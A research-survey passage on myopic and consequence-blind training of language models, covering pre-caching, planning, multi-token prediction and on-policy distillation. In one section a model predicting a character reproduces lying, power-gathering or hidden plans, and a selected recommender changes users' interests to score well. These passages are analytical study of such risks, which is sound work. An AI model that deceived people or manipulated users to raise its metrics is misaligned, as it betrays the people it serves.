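
Defecting always gains half a point now and lowers the next step's reward by a full point. The learner was supposed to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect. REINFORCE, set to ignore all later rewards, defected. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, the learners often cooperated.

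Part of the explanation is that selection depends on results over a longer period than each update does. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE, which used the total reward between its updates, cooperation appeared only if those updates were more than one step apart. But population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. The researchers think this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so it tends to be in the better row of the table.

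A simple learner such as Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, can make the same mistake without any selection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, although it too was set to ignore later rewards. It mostly repeated its previous action, so it tried cooperating largely in the good row and defecting largely in the bad one. Leaving later rewards out of the objective is therefore not always enough to make a learner behave myopically.

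Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. This brought the results of both tests back to nearly normal, but with ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

It worked less well in their third experiment, a simulated news recommender. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the recommendations came back less often. Population-based training reached high accuracy sooner than ordinary training and changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. The simulation made some change inevitable, but once accuracy passed 60%, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

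Developers of language models also compare many training runs and keep the best. If they compare the loss on a fixed set of texts, this selection is as consequence-blind as the training, because a model's outputs can't change the texts. But if they compare how long users stay or how people rate whole conversations, a model can score well by changing its users. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023) proposed using the prisoner's dilemma to look for such tendencies in language models directly.

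### Training on text by earlier models

Training text now includes the output of earlier language models, so a model's predictions can affect what its successors learn from. The 2023 post predicted that the share of such text would grow and concluded that the assumptions behind consequence-blindness partly fail. They still hold within a single training run, because text from earlier models is as fixed as the rest of the data.

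The forecast formula describes a simple case. Suppose that people begin a text with *a* half of the time, the current model does so with probability $p$, and 60% of the next model's training text comes from the current model. The share of *a* in that text is

$$0.4\times0.5+0.6p=0.2+0.6p$$

If each new model learns its training text accurately, an error shrinks by 40% per generation and the models return to 0.5. Without human text, the formula becomes $f(p)=p$, and every error persists.

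Selection changes this result too. Suppose that websites keep texts beginning with *a* twice as often as the others, perhaps because readers like predictable texts, and that model output still makes up 60% of the training text. The models then settle at about 0.69. Every gradient was consequence-blind, but the models learned the websites' preference by training on the texts they kept. In practice people choose which model outputs to publish, share and delete, so some selection of this kind is likely. It favors whatever text people prefer, which need not be text that is easy to continue.

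The post's second concern was that a model might detect that it is reading its own output. Text that a model generates drifts away from what a person would write, and the post reported that larger models often detect this and continue as if they were language models. It is unclear what such a model should predict, because the correct continuation is then whatever it writes. The evidence was anecdotal. One commenter doubted the claim and asked for examples, and another confirmed it from experience but wasn't allowed to share the outputs.

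### Predicting a schemer

Consequence-blindness also does not limit which behavior a model can learn. People choose their words to achieve things, and teacher forcing trains a model to reproduce those choices. A model that predicts a skilled negotiator's emails will write emails that get concessions, even though no concession ever affected its loss. Likewise, a model that predicts a character who lies, gathers power or hides a plan will reproduce that behavior.

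The post distinguishes the predictor from the characters it simulates. If a model predicts a power-seeking character, the power is for the character, not the model. This doesn't make the output less harmful, because an email that tricks someone into giving up a password works equally well either way. The distinction matters more for prevention, because a character depends on the prefix and can be replaced by changing the prompt, while a goal of the model's own would persist across prompts.

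But a character can also persist, because in free-running mode the model's own text becomes the evidence for who is writing. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, once an answer had started wrong, models seemed to continue it as a wrong answer. Similarly, after a model writes the first half of a deception, the second half may be the most likely continuation.

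## Whether teacher-forced models prepare for later tokens: tests since 2024

Teacher forcing ignores how a model's own words would affect the text that follows, but it can still teach the model to prepare for later tokens, because the losses on those tokens also train the hidden states at earlier positions. Suppose a text gives two numbers to multiply, followed by "The answer is" and the product. The words "answer" and "is" are easy to predict, so the model could use the computation at those positions to start multiplying.

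### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Earlier studies had predicted tokens several places ahead from a single hidden state. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compared two explanations. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model learns to compute features that don't help predict the next token but will help predict later ones. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token are also the ones that later predictions need, so the model computes them without being trained to prepare for later tokens.

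The two explanations make different predictions about what happens without the hidden-state path. Let $\theta_i$ be the copy of the parameters that the model uses at position $i$ (all copies are equal), and let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$. The gradient of the total loss splits into two sums:

$$\nabla L=\sum_j\nabla_{\theta_j}\ell_j+\sum_j\sum_{i<j}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The first sum trains the computation at each position to make that position's own prediction. The second trains earlier computation to help later predictions, and only this sum can teach pre-caching. Wu and colleagues' "myopic training" removes the second sum. The model still learns to use earlier hidden states at later positions, but the software treats the states themselves as constants.

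They call parameters $\tilde\theta$ myopic if

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

The last argument sets the computation at position $i$, and the others set it at earlier positions. In a myopic model, no change to the last argument can improve the average prediction while the earlier computation stays fixed. This has the same form as Demski's loss with two channels, except that the blocked channel runs through hidden states instead of text. Wu and colleagues proved that myopic training converges to such a solution if the loss is strongly convex and meets some further conditions. Real networks don't meet these conditions, so the definition is only a guide for language models.

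The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest loss a myopic model can reach and the lowest loss any model can reach. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap is small.

### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching should help a great deal. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a coin flip $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$. The correct answer is

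$$y_n=\begin{cases}x_n&\text{if }z_n=0\\[2pt]\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})&\text{if }z_n=1\end{cases}$$

The sum covers only earlier numbers, so the sine of the current number never helps with the current answer. But a two-layer model can compute one sine per position in its first layer and add up the previous ten in its second. Without this preparation, it has to compute ten sines at once in a single layer.

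| $p$ | Chance that a given sine is ever needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26 on this scale, so the myopic models learned little or nothing. The ordinary models computed the sine in their first layer even at $p=0.01$, where nine out of ten results are never used.

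Multiplication gave a similar result. After ordinary training, a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, compared with 26% after myopic training. Wu and colleagues also padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros. The ordinary model did better with the padding, apparently because it used the extra positions for computation. The myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Its training did not reward useful computation at a zero, and the longer input probably made the relevant digits harder to find.

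### The gap in language models

The gap between ordinary and myopic training was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of the smallest GPT-2 design (124 million parameters) from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The cross-entropy was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version given only the current token. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from earlier tokens, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis at this size.

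They also measured how much accuracy the ordinary model gives up on its current prediction to help with later ones. They froze it and trained a second model that read the frozen model's hidden states for all earlier positions, so the second model only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. An ordinary model of this size therefore departs from value myopia, but only slightly.

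Wu and colleagues tested the effect of scale using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward, and they concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest model. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 comparison because every Pythia model had already gone through ordinary pretraining. Myopic fine-tuning on 10 million short sequences had to undo any pre-caching the model had learned, and the larger models trained at lower learning rates, so part of the growing gap could come from incomplete adjustment. The experiments may also underestimate pre-caching, because sequences of 64 tokens leave little room for long-range preparation.

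The 2023 post on myopia drew on unpublished experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, that had already found the same pattern. Researchers trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data, and tuned the training settings separately for each design. Cutting the gradients barely hurt performance at 117 million parameters but hurt it more as the models got larger. If the models were trained from scratch, as the description suggests, the results avoid the main weakness of the Pythia experiments. But the researchers warned against treating their results as strong evidence.

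The results of both sets of experiments point in the same direction, but neither set shows how large the gap is in a current model, which may have hundreds of times as many parameters and process texts thousands of times as long.

### Features that transfer between positions

A model with a small myopia gap can still have features that don't help it predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, give a third explanation for such features, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so when it learns to compute a feature that is useful at some positions, it also computes that feature at others, where it may be useless.

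In one of their toy tasks, the first half of a sequence is random and the second half repeats whichever token was most frequent in the first. Counting tokens doesn't help the model predict the random half, but it still learns to count there, partly because it needs the count later and partly because the same parameters do the counting in the second half. In a harder task, the model must predict the token that most often followed "A". One layer must mark each token that comes after an "A", and a later layer must count the marked tokens. Myopic models could not learn this task at all, because marking a token does not help prediction at that token's position.

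Rofin and colleagues then estimated how much each part of the gradient contributed to a feature over a whole training run. They studied a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello and represents the state of the board internally. For squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next, the 95% interval for the contribution was 2.9 to 9.9 for circuit sharing and 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching. The interval for direct training on the next move included zero. The model also represented these squares less accurately than the others, which may explain why other researchers had found its representation of the board fragile.

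### A path that teacher forcing fails to find

The studies above assume that a model can learn to prepare for later tokens if doing so lowers the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a simple planning task where teacher forcing fails to teach a model to prepare.

The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead out from one starting point. The model receives all the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and must write out the path between them. For example, let the start be 7 and the goal 5, with these two paths:

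- 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 6 → 2 → 5

The correct answer is 7, 6, 2, 5. The easy way to find it is to work backwards from 5. Only 2 leads to 5, only 6 leads to 2, and 7 leads to 6. The model has to do all of this before it writes the 6.

Under teacher forcing, the true prefix reveals most of the answer. When the model has to predict the 2, its prefix already contains the 6, so it can look up the connection that starts at 6. The same lookup works for every later step and requires no planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

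The trick doesn't work for the first step, because both 3 and 6 follow 7. Once the model has learned the trick, only this step could still teach it to plan. The later losses are close to zero, so they send almost no gradient back through the hidden states. The loss on the first step gives no partial credit. A model that performs three of four backward lookups correctly still ends up at the wrong node, and scores no better than one that performs none. If each of five lookups has ten candidate operations, the model has to find one combination out of 100,000 with almost no guidance. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove an exponential lower bound of this kind, but only under assumptions about how the learner searches.

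Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent design, on 200,000 graphs for each shape. All the models fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. Training the smaller models for up to 500 epochs didn't help. To check for the cheat, they put a randomly chosen neighbor of the start into the prefix. In nearly every case the models followed the path through that neighbor to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

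Compounding error can't explain this result, because the mistake comes at the first step, when the prefix is still correct. A model that planned would have the lowest loss, so the objective isn't at fault in principle either. Foster and colleagues assumed in their guarantee for teacher forcing that the optimizer finds the best available model, which it doesn't do here.

### Removing the true prefix

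If the revealed prefix causes the failure, hiding it should help. In what they called teacherless training, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the model's input with a row of identical dummy tokens, so that the model had to predict every node of the path from the graph alone. On most graphs, the models couldn't fit even the training data. On some of the easier ones, they fit the training data and also learned to solve new graphs. In the run that Bachmann and Nagarajan examined closely, accuracy rose first for the later nodes and then for the earlier ones, as it would if the model had discovered the backward method by itself.

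Reversing the answer worked more reliably. When the models had to write 5, 2, 6, 7, each step became a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. So the networks could learn the backward method by gradient descent. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that teacherless training didn't work consistently, but still counts the cases where it did as evidence that teacher forcing is the problem.

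Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models trained on stories have a similar problem. A novelist may decide on a backstory first, then write the conflict that it will resolve. A model that reads the conflict and the backstory can predict the resolution by simple deduction, so it may never learn that the novelist planned them together. They don't test this idea. Unlike the graphs, ordinary text contains many dependencies of different lengths, some of them easy, so a model can learn to look one word ahead before it has to look ten ahead.

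### Multi-token prediction and future summaries

A milder remedy keeps the true prefix but asks for more than the next token. In multi-token prediction, additional outputs (called heads) predict the tokens after it from the same prefix:

$$L_{\text{MTP}}=-\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(x_{t+k}\mid x_{\le t})$$

With $K=1$, this is ordinary training. With $K=2$, the model has to predict the second node of the path before it is given the first, so a single lookup is not enough. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) examined very small star graphs, with two paths of three nodes. After training with $K=2$, the first layer attended sharply to the goal when the model had to choose the middle node, as the backward method requires. Ordinary training did not produce this pattern.

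The benefit reaches only as far as the extra heads do. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, found that multi-token prediction with one extra head failed on graphs with two paths of length 6 and did even worse at length 8. Four extra heads still couldn't solve the longer graphs. Their own method, future summary prediction, uses one extra head to predict a summary of the text to come. They tried two kinds of summary:

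- The first is a list of which tokens will appear in a long stretch of the future, in any order. On both sizes of star graph, this gave perfect accuracy.
- The second comes from another language model that reads the text backwards. The head learns to predict that model's hidden state, which should contain mainly what is relevant to the next token.

The learned summary works better than the simple list when many later tokens are unrelated to the current one. In one test, each sequence consisted of several independent groups of tokens. With more than six groups, the simple list no longer sped up training, but the learned summary kept its advantage.

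Mahajan and colleagues also pretrained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Learned summaries improved results on mathematics and programming tests by up to 5% compared with ordinary and multi-token training. All the methods used the same data, but the new one needs more computation per token because it also trains the backward model.

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) names DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 as large models that use multi-token prediction. It proposes an easier task, in which one extra head predicts the order in which tokens will appear. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists several more variants and concludes that predicting some representation of future tokens can make pretraining considerably more data-efficient.

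All of these methods take their targets from fixed text, so they remain consequence-blind. In the two-token language, an extra head would have to predict the second token before the first is known. Its lowest possible loss is 1.5 bits, which it reaches by giving *c* a probability of ½ and *d* and *e* ¼ each. That minimum doesn't depend on $p$, the probability the model gives to *a*, so $p$ stays at 0.5. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) makes the related point that multi-token pretraining still only improves the accuracy of individual predictions or of short blocks.

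### Planning a rhyme

Evidence from inside trained language models shows that at least some prepare for later tokens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

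To trace how the model chose the last word, the researchers trained a substitute network whose internal units, called features, often stand for a single recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

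Lindsey and colleagues report that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

Other models plan less. The small Gemma-2-2B finished the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no sign that it had chosen the rhyme in advance. Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested three model families and found that the coming rhyme could be read from the hidden state at the line break, more clearly in larger models. A model can hold this information without using it, so the paper also describes a stricter test, which replaces the hidden state with one from a poem with another rhyme and checks whether the new line ends differently. Only the 27-billion-parameter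 Gemma-3 passed.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, similarly say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. One of their tests used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" before it can write "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Switching off its "accountant" features made it worse at this. In couplets, even the larger models often identified a rhyme early but rarely adapted the rest of the line to it.

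The "accountant" example doesn't require pre-caching, because the model must represent the noun to predict the very next token, and the loss on that token is enough to teach it to do so. A rhyme chosen at the line break is a better candidate for pre-caching because it is mainly useful several words later. But the rhyme may also help a little in predicting the first word of the line, and none of these interventions shows which part of the gradient produced the plan.

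It is also uncertain how much of this planning comes from teacher forcing. Anthropic trains its Claude assistants with reinforcement learning after pretraining, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's training had rewarded word choices for their consequences. Hanna and Ameisen's main results concern instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models. Instruction tuning is further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it often includes reinforcement learning. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that measures of planning rose with both instruction tuning and model size, and that planning was weak in the smallest models tested. The clearest evidence about teacher forcing alone comes from models that researchers trained themselves, such as the GPT-2 versions of Wu and colleagues. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained only to predict the next token can carry information about distant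 tokens when a path-finding task requires it, so the failure on star graphs doesn't extend to every path-finding task.

### Looking ahead without steering

Poets choose words to set up a later rhyme, so a model has to anticipate their plans to predict what they write. Planning a rhyme therefore need not contradict consequence-blindness, even though the model chooses its words for the sake of a later one.

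Suppose that after a certain first line, half of poets end the second line with "rabbit" and half with "habit", and that lines ending in "habit" are one bit easier to predict. A consequence-blind model that has learned this distribution plans each ending half the time, then writes a line that leads to it. If training used the model's own lines and kept the consequence term, the probability of "habit" would rise to about 0.66, as it did for *a* in the two-token language. Both models plan, and an experimenter could redirect either by changing the hidden state at the line break. The experimenter could tell them apart only by comparing how often each model chooses the easier ending with how often poets do.

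## On-policy distillation: a student's own text, marked token by token

DAgger needed an expert who could name the right action in any state the learner reached. For text, a stronger language model can fill that role because it gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary after any prefix, even a badly written one.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to get small models that are cheap to run. Ordinary distillation is a kind of teacher forcing, although the "teacher" in that term is the data rather than a model. The student is given prefixes from the data or from text the teacher wrote, and learns to predict either the next token of that text or the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The student therefore gets no practice at continuing its own text.

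In on-policy distillation, the student writes first:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher computes its next-token probabilities at every prefix of that answer. This takes one parallel pass, because the text already exists.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each of those prefixes.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, presented the method as imitation learning with an expert who can be questioned.

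### Which part of the gradient each version keeps

Let $p_\theta$ be the student and $p_T$ the teacher. At each prefix the student reaches, its mark is the reverse divergence between their next-token probabilities:

$$d_t=KL\big[p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big]$$

A lower mark is better. Adding up the marks along each text and averaging over the student's texts gives $KL[p_\theta\|p_T]$, the reverse divergence between whole texts. Huszár had considered this divergence impractical to train on, but a teacher can supply an estimate of the missing true probabilities. The gradient has the same two terms as any loss on sampled text:

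$$\nabla KL[p_\theta\|p_T]=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\nabla d_t\Big]+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\sum_{s>t}d_s\Big]$$

Agarwal and colleagues keep only the first term. They don't backpropagate through the student's sampling, which they say makes training stable and efficient. Their method, GKD, also works with other divergences, and it can train on a mix of the student's texts and texts from a fixed dataset.

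*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) keeps both terms. It splits the gradient into a single-step part and a "long" part, in which each token's training signal also depends on how well the student and teacher agree on all later tokens.

The third version appears in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). It runs on reinforcement learning software, and the reward for each sampled token is $\log p_T-\log p_\theta$. The software's discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ tokens later by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=1$, the update contains the whole consequence term. The lab set $\gamma$ to zero, so each token's update uses only that token's own reward. It acknowledged that a higher value would be more correct mathematically, but had not found that it improved performance.

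Averaged over many samples, the update with $\gamma=0$ equals the first term. It therefore does not account for how a token affects later ones, even though the code looks like reinforcement learning. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this as the usual practice and calls the update a "semi-gradient" because it treats the sampled prefixes as fixed.

### A student that can't finish what it starts

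If the student could match the teacher at every prefix, all the marks would be zero and the versions would agree, but they differ for a student that can't. In the two-token language, suppose the teacher is perfect but the student, however long it trains, follows *b* with *d* 90% of the time and *e* 10%. Its mark on the second token is then 0 after *a* and 0.53 bits after *b*.

With token-by-token marking, the first token's mark depends only on $p$, the probability of *a*, and is best at $p=0.5$. Half of the student's texts then start with *b* and get a bad mark on the second token. Training can't improve that second token, and it doesn't count the bad mark against the earlier choice of *b*.

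The divergence between whole texts does count it:

$$KL[p_\theta\|p_T]=p\log_2 2p+(1-p)\log_2 2(1-p)+0.53\,(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p=1/(1+2^{-0.53})$, or about 0.59.

| Bits | $p=0.5$ | $p\approx0.59$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on the first token | 0 | 0.024 |
| Average mark on the second token | 0.266 | 0.217 |
| Reverse divergence of whole texts | 0.266 | 0.241 |
| Extra loss on texts the teacher writes | 0.368 | 0.393 |

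The student has learned to avoid what it continues badly. Its own texts now look more like the teacher's, but it predicts the teacher's texts slightly less well. If the mark after *b* were five bits, the best $p$ would be 0.97.

The earlier drift to 0.66 came from the uncertainty after *b*. Here that uncertainty adds no penalty because the teacher shares it, and the student is penalized only for its own mistakes.

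Avoidance can be useful. A small model that usually gets proofs by induction wrong is better off trying another kind of proof. But avoidance is a problem if the student is supposed to reproduce the teacher's full range of answers, because some of them will be missing.

### Empty answers and repeated phrases

Gu and colleagues found that, in practice, the term for later tokens favored short texts and led the student to give empty answers. Nearly every token adds some divergence, so stopping early keeps the total low. At 0.1 bits per token, a 10-token answer adds up to 1 bit and a 100-token answer to 10 bits.

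Small students also sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. This is probably because a phrase that has already appeared several times is likely to appear again, so the teacher, like the student, assigns a high probability to further repetitions.

Gu and colleagues responded with three changes. They computed the single-step part exactly, by summing over the whole vocabulary, which reduced the noise. They sampled from a mixture of 80% student and 20% teacher probabilities. They also divided the sum of later marks by the number of remaining tokens. This last change removes the advantage of short answers, but training then no longer follows the exact gradient of the whole-text divergence. The figure of 0.59 applies to the original objective, and the final algorithm could converge to a different value.

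A teacher can assign high probability to a bad continuation once the text is already bad, as it does with the repeated phrases. They are a counterexample to Thinking Machines Lab's description of the reverse divergence as "unhackable", which it justifies by saying that a low value always means behavior that is likely under the teacher. With $\gamma=0$, at least, training doesn't reward the student for getting into that situation.

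Noise is another reason to leave out the consequence term. Long reasoning texts often reach 10,000 tokens, and if the marks on that many later tokens vary independently, the standard deviation of their sum is 100 times that of a single mark.

Leaving the term out also does less harm than one might expect, because a good teacher's marks already partly account for where a token leads. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because the cubes melt. A 4-billion-parameter student treated it as plain arithmetic. The much larger teacher gave the worst marks to tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning, and did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

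That foresight is about what the teacher would write next. In the two-token language, *b* is a good start for a teacher that can finish the text properly, but the teacher's marks don't show that this student can't.

### Results and costs

Agarwal and colleagues tested GKD with a 3-billion-parameter teacher from the T5 family and students of 77 to 800 million parameters. All the students had already been trained on reference answers, because a teacher's feedback isn't useful when the student's text is incoherent. Averaged over the student sizes, GKD improved on the starting student by 2.1 times as much as ordinary distillation methods did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in grade-school math.

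These ratios can make small gains sound large. In translation, the smallest student started at 25.58 BLEU and the teacher scored 28, so matching the teacher would have added less than 2.5 points. The savings in data are more impressive. The smallest student, trained on 5% of the news articles and no reference summaries, outperformed one trained by ordinary distillation on all the articles with references. In math, results generally kept improving as the student's own texts grew from a quarter of the training material to all of it.

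Gu and colleagues tested instruction following, with GPT-4 as the judge. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 76.4 on one test set, compared with 73.7 for ordinary distillation and 79.0 for its 13-billion-parameter teacher. These results don't show how much the term for later tokens contributed, because the source of the prefixes and the direction of the divergence also changed.

The Qwen3 Technical Report, which describes a family of open models, gives the best-known compute figures, and Thinking Machines Lab reproduces them. Both later methods started from ordinary distillation. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

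| | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored 6.8 points higher on AIME 2024 with a tenth of the compute. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap in scores amounts to about two problems, but the difference in compute is too large to dismiss.

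Thinking Machines Lab then tried to reproduce the result. An 8-billion-parameter student reached 60% on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation on 400,000 prompts, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company did not run ordinary distillation long enough to reach 70%, but estimated by extending a trend line that it would take about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation. The lower figure leaves out the computation for generating the teacher's texts because they already exist.

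None of these comparisons includes the compute used to train the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab's teacher, Qwen3-8B, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so distillation passed on an ability that the teacher had already gained through that training. As with DAgger's expert, the student may also copy choices that the teacher learned to make because of their consequences.

That teacher was no larger than the student, so the teacher doesn't need to be larger. It can even be a copy of the student that has more information. In *GRAFT*, Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan which software tools to use and in what order. A frozen copy of the model received the correct plan and marked the student's attempts, while the student received only the user's request.

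### Repairing compressed models

In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied on-policy distillation to quantized models, which save memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. They compressed models from 16 bits per weight to fewer than three, then used ordinary distillation to try to restore the lost abilities. Three Qwen3 models recovered 86% of their original performance on questions that required no writing, 56% to 59% on tasks with answers of about 130 tokens, 27% at about 410 tokens and 16% at about 3,200.

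Errors that build up over the model's own text would produce this pattern. Harder problems also tend to have longer answers, so difficulty may explain part of it. But the models often failed by getting stuck in loops and writing until they ran out of space, which also points to accumulating errors. The table shows results for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on the math test MATH-500. The first two rows come from 200 of the problems.

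| | Original model | Compressed, ordinary distillation | Then the on-policy stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that end in repetition | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Answers that run out of space | 27% | 95% | 53% |
| Correct answers | 27.2% | 10.4% | 24.2% |

Across four models at two levels of compression, the on-policy stage raised retained performance on MATH-500 from 35% to 70%. Continuing ordinary distillation for the same number of steps helped much less.

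The on-policy stage also rewarded correct answers and working programs, so the teacher's marks don't account for all of the improvement. The smallest model also had a larger model as its teacher. After training, it scored 43.1% on grade-school math problems, compared with 41.6% before compression, so it had more than recovered the ability it lost. The decline in loops is still good evidence that training on its own text helped.

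### When the teacher reads the student's mistakes

According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 showed a shared shift towards such methods by 2026. Researchers were also finding limits. One is that the teacher receives unfamiliar prefixes when it marks a weak student's text, because it normally continues good text written by humans or by itself. A teacher-forced model has the same problem when it generates.

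Wang and colleagues named this problem "reversed exposure bias" in *Backtracking When It Strays*. Part of their evidence is that the teacher consistently gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did, and so mostly discouraged them. But that would happen on average with any teacher, because the average of $\log p_\theta-\log p_T$ over the student's own choices is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

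The 2026 work on position bias provides more direct evidence, from a test of whether a teacher could reach the right answer by continuing a student's unfinished solution. The longer the student's part was, the closer the teacher's success rate fell to the student's. Some decline is unavoidable, because a teacher that takes over near the end of a wrong solution has little room to fix it. Even so, a teacher that can't reach the right answer from a partial solution is unlikely to give good guidance on how to continue it.

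Wang and colleagues therefore bring the teacher in earlier:

1. The student writes one reasoning step at a time. The teacher scores each step by the average probability it gives to the step's tokens (a geometric mean).
2. A step passes if its score is above a threshold. The threshold is lower where the teacher itself is uncertain, since several continuations may then be acceptable.
3. When a step fails, the method looks back for the step where the score fell most sharply, and the teacher writes a correct continuation from just before it.
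4. The training text joins the student's faulty attempt to the teacher's correction, with a transition between them.

The student then trains on these finished texts, which show it how to recover from the kinds of mistakes it makes. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of about 3% on reasoning tasks.

### Early and late tokens

The usual objective gives equal weight to every token. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* tested this weighting with a 0.6-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Marking only the first 30% of each answer worked at least as well as marking all of it, but when the teacher marked only the last 30%, the student learned almost nothing.

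One explanation is that the teacher is unreliable. Another is that early tokens affect everything after them, so a student that learns to start well reaches better prefixes later, even though the training gave the early tokens no credit for this. Training only on the endings leaves the student still starting badly, with little chance to recover. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

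The proposed remedy gives each token a weight that falls as disagreement builds up:

$$w_t=1-\frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|A_k|}$$

Here $A_k$ is the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probability for token $k$, and $T$ is the length of the answer. If 40% of the total disagreement comes before a token, that token has a weight of 0.6. The weights carry a stop-gradient, so an early token still gets no credit for keeping later disagreement low.

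After ten training steps, a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 49.3% on the 2025 AIME competition with the weights and 42.4% without them. By the end of training, the scores were 49.7% with the weights and 48.0% without, so most of the benefit is faster learning.

### Similar gains without sampling

Generating new student text at every step is slow, so some researchers try to reuse old text or avoid sampling altogether. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) treats distillation with the reverse divergence as a form of reinforcement learning and derives a least-squares objective that can learn from text sampled earlier.

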